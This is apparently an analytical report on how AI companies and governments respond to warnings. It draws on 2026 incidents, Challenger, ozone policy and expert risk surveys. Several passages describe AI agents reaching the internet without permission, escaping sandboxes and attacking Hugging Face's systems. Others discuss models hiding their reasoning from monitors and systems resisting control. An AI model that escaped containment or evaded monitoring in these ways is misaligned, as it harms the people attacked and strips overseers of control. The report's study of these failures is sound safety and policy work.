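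OpenAI twice stopped its most valuable work without an agreement that its rivals would do the same, which is evidence against the strongest form of the view that competition decides everything. But the pauses were short, and a company that can stop for 11 days may still be unable to stop for a year.

### What happens to employees who warn

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR.

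All three had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that would write out less of their reasoning, which would remove one of the best ways to catch an agent misbehaving. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal that companies should agree not to build such models, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. With OpenAI's permission, he also gave Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators, a version without company secrets, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

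OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why the company fired them. After a news site published details of Astra's design in September, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked to see the researchers' private messages to Greenblatt and found that some had been set to disappear. OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny leaking anything, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said that OpenAI gave him its reasons only verbally and without details, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

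Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because a company could investigate a leak for legitimate reasons or as a cover for punishing critics. Either way, the dismissals may discourage warnings. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute, but people who don't know what the three did wrong would naturally be cautious.

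The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its cooperation with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' public letter, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had let METR and Redwood researchers work inside the company as part of a pilot project.

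OpenAI has been in similar disputes before. In April 2024 it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped these terms in May 2024, after journalists revealed them.

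Since January 2026, a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has forbidden developers of the most advanced models from punishing an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

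The protection has gaps that matter in cases like this one:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws.
- The employee must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody with suitable authority inside the company. Journalists and groups such as METR are not on the list.
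- Concern about a design that the company might adopt later may not count as a specific and substantial danger.

The three researchers would therefore have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI punished them for what they told their managers rather than for what they told METR. A law of this kind may compensate a researcher years later, but it does not make anyone listen to the warning in time.

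Clear permission to talk to outsiders might help more. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It also told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models, so they now know what they may say. But model design is the subject that worried the OpenAI researchers, and METR may learn late about a design that makes models harder to monitor.

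### Which warnings led to action

The table compares warnings for which the decision is reasonably well documented.

| Warning | Known harm outside the company | Did the public know? | Cost of acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers' doubts about GPT-4o | None | No | A later launch | Released it |
| Tumbler Ridge account | None | No | Some users' privacy | Banned the account, did not tell police |
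| Alert of 27 June | None | No | Interrupting a test | Carried on |
| Compromised service, 5 July | None | No | Two days of testing | Repaired it and resumed |
| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | Serious | Yes, about the attack | Weeks of major training | Stopped the test, then paused training |
| Internet access, 20 September | From earlier incidents | About earlier incidents | 11 days of major training | Paused |
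| Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | From earlier incidents | About earlier incidents | A product launch | Shelved it |

In late May and again on 20 September, OpenAI's staff found that an agent had reached the internet without permission. The company carried on in May, but in September it stopped its most important work for 11 days. Much the same people were in charge both times, but by September the attack on Hugging Face had shown what could follow, and the public was watching.

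Actual harm and public exposure came together, so it is hard to say which mattered more. OpenAI stopped its test on 20 July, before it had told the public about its role, which suggests that harm was enough to prompt its first steps. The Medicare case suggests that exposure matters more in getting a company to tell others. OpenAI knew about the breach for four weeks without informing the victim, and Kwon apologised after the prime minister had made the breach public.

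Cost explains little about which precautions the companies took. They did not interrupt one test on 27 June or tell the police about one account, though both steps would have been cheap and the pauses cost far more. If leaders had mainly weighed money against danger, they would probably have taken the cheap precautions first. A better explanation is that the people who received the early warnings did not see how serious they were. Cost may have had more influence on how long the pauses lasted.

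Rules fixed beforehand have a mixed record. Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board, and in the Tumbler Ridge case the threshold gave leaders a reason not to act. But the fact that Astra was approaching the "Critical" level contributed to a pause. A rule seems to help if somebody has to apply it before work can continue, and if it specifies what happens when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's 30-minute rule leads to a pause when there is doubt, whereas under its old threshold for calling the police, nobody called in doubtful cases.

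Whether companies act on a warning also seems to depend on the rank of the person giving it. The testers of GPT-4o and the employees who wanted to call the police had to persuade somebody above them, and failed. By contrast, executives received regular reports during the response to the attack on Hugging Face. But access to senior people was not enough for the proposal on model design. Balesni had discussed it with a board member, and OpenAI's research leaders agreed with its aim but said it required an industry-wide commitment. The companies have answered calls for a slowdown in the same way.

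The most common failure in these cases was that someone junior saw a warning sign and either misjudged it or could not get it to the person with the power to stop the work. None of the cases clearly involves a leader who believed a catastrophe was likely and went ahead anyway. Failures of judgement and communication are easier to fix than indifference, but a company that overlooks its own agents' escape attempts for weeks could lose control of a more dangerous system even without a malicious employee.

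### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Counting known cases would give a misleading estimate of how often AI companies ignore warnings. When a company ignores a warning that comes true, there are victims, investigators and news reports, but a heeded warning or a false alarm is often recorded only in an internal message.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are real. It acts on 900 and ignores 100, including 5 of the real ones. Those five lead to harm that everybody hears about, while the public learns of only 1% of the rest. Outsiders would then know of about six ignored warnings and nine heeded ones. They would conclude that the company ignores 40% of warnings, when the true figure is 10%. They would also think that ignored warnings nearly always come true, since five of the six did, although 95 of the 100 ignored warnings were false alarms.

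The public record can also make a company look more careful than it is, because companies like to publicise their caution. Imagine a worse company that ignores 600 of its 1,000 warnings, including 30 of the 50 real ones. The public would hear about roughly 36 of these. If the company also announced 54 of the 400 warnings it had heeded, ignored warnings would again make up 40% of the known cases, as with the more careful company, even though this one ignores 60% of its warnings.

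When a company heeds a warning, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI may have prevented a disaster by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, or it may have held back a harmless product. People can also count warnings differently. The signs that preceded the attack on Hugging Face could count as three ignored warnings or one.

Companies also cannot report what they have not noticed. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach, and of many others among the more than 100 organisations it notified, only because an attack it could not overlook led it to search its records. A company that never searches will appear to have a better record than one that does. OpenAI's large number of cases is therefore poor evidence that it is more careless than its rivals.

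Investigators who depend on a company's permission may add to the bias. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace an incident to its causes and check whether the planned fixes would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on an online copy of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, proposed legally requiring companies to accept such investigations after serious incidents.

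Compulsory investigations would reveal more about the disasters, but they would still start from the warnings that came true. To estimate a rate, an outside evaluator would need a random sample of all the serious alerts a company received, including those its staff dismissed, and a record of who decided how to handle each one and why. OpenAI's new system for alerting staff could provide much of this if the company kept the records and let someone else choose the sample.

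## What governments and other industries have done when warned

Governments and older industries received warnings long before AI companies did. Researchers have studied some of the worst disasters that followed, partly to find out whether the people in charge were reckless or had stopped seeing the danger.

### The Challenger launch

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, when the temperature was 36°F (2°C). Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of its booster rockets. One seal failed to hold back the hot gas, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven crew members. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, managers at the company overruled them under pressure from NASA.

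The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the disaster because she thought NASA had broken its safety rules to keep to a schedule. *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) reports that she realised about halfway through a year of reading testimony that she had made "a tremendous mistake". The actions she had considered violations were consistent with NASA's rules.

Vaughan called what she found the "normalization of deviance". People inside an organisation gradually come to accept something that outsiders would consider plainly unsafe. No test could reproduce all the forces on a shuttle in flight, so NASA's engineers expected problems and learned from each one. With the O-rings, this went wrong in four steps:

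1. Engineers examined the boosters after a flight and found a problem with the seals.
2. They worked out a likely cause and tried a remedy, such as extra heat-resistant putty.
3. The next shuttle came back safely, so the remedy seemed to have worked.
4. NASA came to regard the remaining fault as an acceptable risk and kept flying.

The safe flights were weaker evidence than they seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance that all 24 would be safe. The record was even weaker evidence about that morning's launch, because no shuttle had taken off in such cold before.

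Vaughan's account explains why NASA kept flying with a known fault. It is less of an excuse for the final decision to launch, which engineers had specifically advised against. Neither the engineers nor the managers had enough data to prove whether the cold was dangerous, and in a case like this the outcome depends on who has to provide the proof.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles before, and NASA had come to accept that too. Vaughan sat on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. In *The Accident’s Organizational Causes*, the board wrote that NASA had described a safety culture in which any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision. *Critical Issues in the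 History of Spaceflight* explains that Vaughan also blamed "structural secrecy", her term for a lack of communication between the layers of NASA's administration.

The repetition 17 years later is good evidence that replacing a few managers would not have been enough. It also suggests that a formal right to halt work does little if people have learned to see the warning signs as routine.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for an AI system in material it reads, such as an email. Willison (2025), discussing Rehberger's essay, wondered whether anyone would care about the problem before it caused a loss big enough to make headlines. OpenAI's decisions to carry on after its agents misbehaved in May and June 2026 look similar to NASA's. But OpenAI made them within weeks rather than years, so its staff may simply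 have misjudged each warning sign.

### Why some warnings persuade people

Governments also receive warnings of war, and often fail to act on the ones that come true. In *Warning about War* (2019), the political scientists Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto challenge the usual explanation that leaders did not want to listen or lacked the will to act. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, and its success depends partly on who gives it, what it contains and what the recipient already believes. A minister might believe a vague warning from a trusted adviser and dismiss a better one from a campaigner. As with the alerts at OpenAI, hindsight can make an ignored warning look clearer than it was.

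AI warnings are especially open to doubt because many of the people who know most about the danger profit from the technology. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, some people suspected the company of making its models sound frightening to impress investors, according to KSAT's *AI models' breakout from human control brings a told-you-so moment* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, noted that the disclosure suited a company that needed to raise money. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", but an official may doubt such a warning from someone who continues to build AI.

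The European Environment Agency published two volumes of case studies called *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and 2013, mostly about hazards that governments were slow to control. In the case of asbestos, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that the dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last common type until 1999. In *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, the agency recalls its earlier judgement that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

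The two explanations suit different dangers. By the end, the evidence against asbestos was overwhelming, but the cost to industry delayed action. Warnings of war are usually uncertain and give leaders little time. AI has some of the disadvantages of both, since the evidence is disputed and changes quickly, and acting on it would be expensive for a very large industry.

### How many alarms prove false

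Officials may hesitate partly because they fear acting on a false alarm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner examined how often this has happened in health and environmental regulation. They collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that regulators overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. High confidence begins at 67% on the scale they used.

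Only four of the 88 cases met this definition. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which damaged some sensitive forests in the eastern United States. In another third, such as the long-term effects of mobile phones, the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the others fell into three groups:

- Nobody had regulated the supposed danger. Some people feared that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella caused autism, for example, but health agencies went on recommending it.
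- Critics had looked at only part of the risk. Some said that fear of accidents had needlessly stopped the building of American nuclear plants, but high costs had also discouraged the companies that would have built them.
- Removing one danger would have created another. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators cut the permitted amount instead of banning them.

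One of the four false alarms was over swine flu in the United States in 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918–1919 pandemic, so the government set aside $135 million for vaccines and tried to immunise the whole population. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths.

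The decision was more reasonable than its result suggests. An influenza pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion in 1957. Assuming a new pandemic would have cost as much and the vaccine would have prevented the entire loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above about 2%. Acting on a warning that turns out to be false can therefore be reasonable if the response costs little compared with the possible harm.

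However, one member of the advisory committee suggested a more cautious option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The minutes show no real discussion of this. According to some experts, David Sencer, the head of the government's disease control centre, talked it over with a few members during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. Some people later blamed his eagerness to act. One determined official can therefore narrow the options in favour of a response as well as against one.

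Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and should not prevent precautions where the evidence justifies them. Their count supports this less than it seems to. They started from a list of complaints about overreaction, not a sample of all warnings, so four out of 88 is not a measure of how often warnings are false. Their definition also leaves out false alarms that regulators never acted on, such as the claim that the vaccine caused autism.

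*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) criticised an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which had appeared in the same journal. Cox thought its methods could label a risk "real" even if nobody had shown any harm. For example, it sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. This might explain why it found so few false alarms.

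The count is still evidence against the claim that precaution has usually proved foolish, since most of the critics' own examples failed to support them. But it is weak evidence about AI, because the largest claimed danger has no precedent and stopping a system may also stop the research that would show whether it was safe.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may commit themselves to ineffective rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

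### The Montreal Protocol

Governments handled the threat to the ozone layer much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but international action was slow. In 1985 British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later strengthened the agreement to phase them out completely.

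Governments signed before scientists had established the cause of the Antarctic loss, so they did not wait for certainty. Several other things helped:

- A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the replacements.
- The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so refusing to join did not bring much advantage.
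- It came into force only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had joined. No government had to fear making the cuts alone.
- Richer countries later paid into a fund that helped poorer ones to comply.
- The damage built up slowly, which allowed governments to start with modest cuts and tighten them as evidence arrived.

Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, and similar treaty rules on trade and membership could ease companies' fear that rivals will overtake them. But a company that gives up superintelligence has no equivalent product to sell instead. Inspectors can also measure chemicals in the air more easily than they can tell what a data centre is doing. Governments had decades to correct their first attempt to protect the ozone layer, but they could not correct a failure that let an AI system permanently escape human control.

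### The debate over AI warning shots

The Antarctic ozone loss did little immediate harm to most people, but it made the danger visible. Some people hope for a similar warning shot from AI, a harmful but survivable incident that moves governments to prevent a worse one.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone should rely on this. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the signs may be too mild to alarm people until it is too late, because a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Models first try to escape only occasionally, and in artificial tests. By the time later models try harder, the behaviour is no longer news. This resembles normalization of deviance, except that the public, and not only engineers, gets used to the danger.

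They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. A superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that left humans time to respond, so any survivable incident would probably involve a weaker one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say that they needed to move faster to build better defences against pandemics, or that the terrorist had fooled the system because it was not intelligent enough.

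Shocks can also fail to produce a sensible response, even when they point to a known danger. Before COVID-19, some experts had warned about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have been enough to stop the riskiest research. They wrote in August 2025 that this research was continuing largely without restriction.

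The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a more encouraging comparison for people who want to prepare. The United States responded partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and took the opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares, who make the comparison, think politicians could use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence in the same way, but only if enough people in government already supported a ban.

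Their last objection is that AI developers cannot learn enough from failures. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires and materials and changed the design. AI developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but they can't inspect it and find the faulty part. This is a real disadvantage, but the Challenger disaster suggests that understanding the parts is not enough, since NASA had examined its O-rings after earlier flights and still misjudged them.

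### What people made of the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first widely recognised test of these predictions. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited, and noted that many people were calling it a "warning shot". Soares was one of them, and OpenAI used the same phrase in August. The event was close to what optimists had hoped for, because a real company was the victim, nobody died, and the developer admitted responsibility.

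People agreed much less about what the warning meant. Soares told KSAT that it was a reason not to make AI models smarter, and that holding back would probably require countries to work together. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, wanted stricter testing and containment before release. Thickstun pointed out that the abilities that let a model attack computers also help people defend them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that every defender needed broad access to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

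Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected even to describing the models as "rogue". She blamed faulty reward functions, which score a model's behaviour in training, and said few people understood the limits of sandboxes. Her explanation makes the event less mysterious but not clearly less dangerous, because badly designed rewards are one of the main causes of misalignment.

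The disagreement supports Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that warning shots would be unclear. Their prediction that people would grow used to warnings has been less accurate so far. They wrote in 2025 that people had responded to earlier signs with "a collective shrug", but in 2026 each new incident brought more attention, companies paused some of their work, and AI became an election issue. People may still lose interest, since only a few months have passed.

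Several incidents in one summer may have made the danger harder to dismiss as a fluke. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), examined cases reported by Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute. In each, a model broke out of its limits and acted against real systems without specific permission. IST took the similar behaviour as a sign that policymakers should pay sustained attention to loss of control. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* said that what happens inside these companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

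In one exit poll from the US midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many people object to data centres because they use so much electricity and water, so the poll does not measure how many voters feared losing control of AI. Their votes could slow AI development even if they had other concerns.

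### Duties and promises by December 2026

A warning shot helps only if it leads to rules or actions that reduce the danger. The table separates laws that bind companies from promises and proposals, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it asks for | Could it stop a dangerous release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general models | Law; enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Yes |
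| California's frontier AI law | Law since January 2026 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect some whistleblowers | No, but the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | No, but the state can seek fines |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors | Only if the company agrees |
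| US–China channel | Agreement between governments | Communicate about AI incidents | No |
| US Senate draft | Proposal | A duty of care, with federal power to block unsafe models | Yes, if it became law |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this kind of test.

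The EU also delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants. The duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Critics can fairly call this a retreat, but it affects everyday uses of AI more than the models most likely to cause a catastrophe.

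In June, US President Trump signed an executive order creating a framework under which federal officials can spend up to a month examining the most advanced AI systems for national security risks before their public release. Trump resisted stronger controls after the summer's incidents. Axios reported in September that he considered a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needed.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord. The signatories left open the possibility of later regulation but relied mainly on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord could spread good habits among companies that want them, but a company that ignored an auditor would face no legal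 penalty under it.

The agreement with China is also modest. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese systems by accident, the channel could help convince China that the attack was not deliberate. The agreement does not commit either country to slow down or to let the other inspect its laboratories.

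Congress had not passed a general law on AI safety by early December, but it was considering several proposals. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

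The elections improved the prospects for legislation. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported that Democrats had won at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They also thought states might act before Congress.

### Who could block or force a response

The new Congress will meet in January, and the person best placed to stop an AI law will be the president. Congress can overrule a veto only with a two-thirds majority in both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. Even if every Democrat voted to overrule, about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote for the bill before it could reach the president.

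Less prominent officials can also obstruct a response. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming heads of House committees lobbied against a special AI committee to protect their own areas of responsibility. Officials who accept the danger and don't want a catastrophe can still delay a response if they care more about something else.

In Utah, a letter from a single White House office helped stop HB 286, a bill that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill had passed a state House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the office wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force,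 so Utah's senators could have ignored it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, later defeated a sitting senator in a primary election with 69.5% of the vote.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but one official, the president, could still put considerable pressure on the states. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and cut off some broadband money to states with laws his administration considered "onerous". An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges.

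A company's board offers less protection against one person's decision if its members depend on a powerful outsider's goodwill.

A response is harder to block when several independent regulators have authority, because any one of them can act when the others miss a danger. This is the strongest argument for letting states keep stricter laws after a national one passes, but it holds only if the regulators gather their own evidence. Several regulators would also stop more harmless systems than one would.

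The opposite danger is that one official could force a drastic response to a false alarm. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes different procedures for different emergencies. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic "circuit-breakers". Stock exchanges already halt trading after a sudden fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when instruments detect a fault. A reluctant executive could not delay such measures because they start without anyone's permission, and a false alarm would do limited damage because they are easy to reverse.

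A system that is deliberately resisting control might learn to avoid an automatic trigger, so Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe steps that would need authorisation at the national security level. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular machines. The most severe could mean shutting down electricity grids and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Nobody has tried his framework, and a system might move too fast for officials to authorise each step.

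Shutdowns that would do more harm if mistaken could require more people to agree. One engineer on duty could be allowed to stop a test for an hour. Cutting off a country's electricity should require several officials who do not answer to the same person, because hospitals, water supplies and food distribution would also fail, and a false alarm could kill a great many people.

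## How much of the risk comes from people and how much from alignment mistakes

Governments and companies have limited money and attention for AI safety. They should give priority to controlling who can build and use powerful systems if reckless or malicious people cause most of the risk, and to alignment research if alignment mistakes do. Experts have estimated how likely various kinds of AI disaster are, but the estimates don't separate these two causes, and one disaster can need both a misaligned system and a person who releases it despite a warning.

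### What experts have estimated

In August 2020 three researchers surveyed 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI:

- A single hostile system takes over the world.
- Many systems accidentally learn in training to seek influence, and later fail catastrophically.
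- Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.

The other two were a war that AI made worse and deliberate misuse outside such a war. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Few respondents divided the probability this evenly. For every scenario, at least one person put the probability at 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less.

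Adding medians can also mislead. The medians for the three misaligned-AI scenarios add up to at most 37.5%, yet the median respondent gave those scenarios 50% in total. Averages are safer to add, and they come to roughly 45% for misaligned AI, 30% for war and misuse, and 25% for everything else.

This survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the respondents had not seen ChatGPT or AI agents that break into other companies' systems. They also rated their own confidence at only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. If a company ignored a failed safety test and then lost control of the system, the survey would have counted that as misaligned AI, so it didn't measure how much ignored warnings mattered.

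*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a larger and more recent comparison that surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the five years to late 2030. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a comparable harm that can't be measured in money, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

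The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks the experts expected to do the most severe harm, and for AI pursuing its own goals. "Business as usual" means nobody takes new precautions against AI risks.

| Risk | What it covers | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that could cause mass harm through skills such as hacking or deception | 21.5% | 12% |
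| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to attack others | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | AI concentrating power and wealth in a few hands | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Misaligned systems | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states releasing unsafe systems in a race | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | AI misleading people by mistake | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

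Experts gave similar figures to weapons and cyberattacks, which involve deliberate harm, and to AI pursuing its own goals. The order of the rows is not reliable. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) overlaps with the one for competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%).

Practical precautions lowered the figures for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics the most, by about 10 percentage points each. This may be because experts consider these problems easier to solve, but Saeri and colleagues point out that higher figures also have more room to fall.

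### Why the percentages cannot be added

The business-as-usual figures in the table add up to about 107% because the categories overlap. Suppose a company rushes to beat a rival and releases a misaligned system, which then uses its hacking skills to shut down power grids on two continents. This one disaster belongs under competitive dynamics, AI pursuing its own goals and dangerous capabilities, so adding the rows would count it three times.

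If every catastrophe in the table also counted as a case of dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. If the six risks were independent, that chance would be 69%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined figure, and they warn against inferring one, because the risks are probably correlated.

The categories also don't divide neatly into people and alignment mistakes. The dangerous capabilities category covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and simple malfunctions. An expert might have given power centralization a high figure because she feared a dictator, or because she expected AI to make a few companies extremely rich at everyone else's expense. Other researchers divide the risks differently, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls the categories in broad surveys of catastrophic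 risk "fairly subjective".

The figures in different rows also come from different people, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and 80 in power centralization. If people tend to study the danger they fear most, every row will be too high. All the experts, however, named the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralization, with 23.5%. AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five.

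### How much the panel and the threshold matter

Both panels were mostly people who already worked on the dangers of AI. The 2020 survey went to staff of leading safety and governance organisations and to some independent researchers. Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked experts to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer. Participants needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. These rules kept out people who knew little about the subject, but probably also many who think the risk is exaggerated, since they are unlikely to spend two years working on it.

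Estimates of the total risk vary far more than the rows in the table do. In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard University audience almost the same question before and after Soares spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference.

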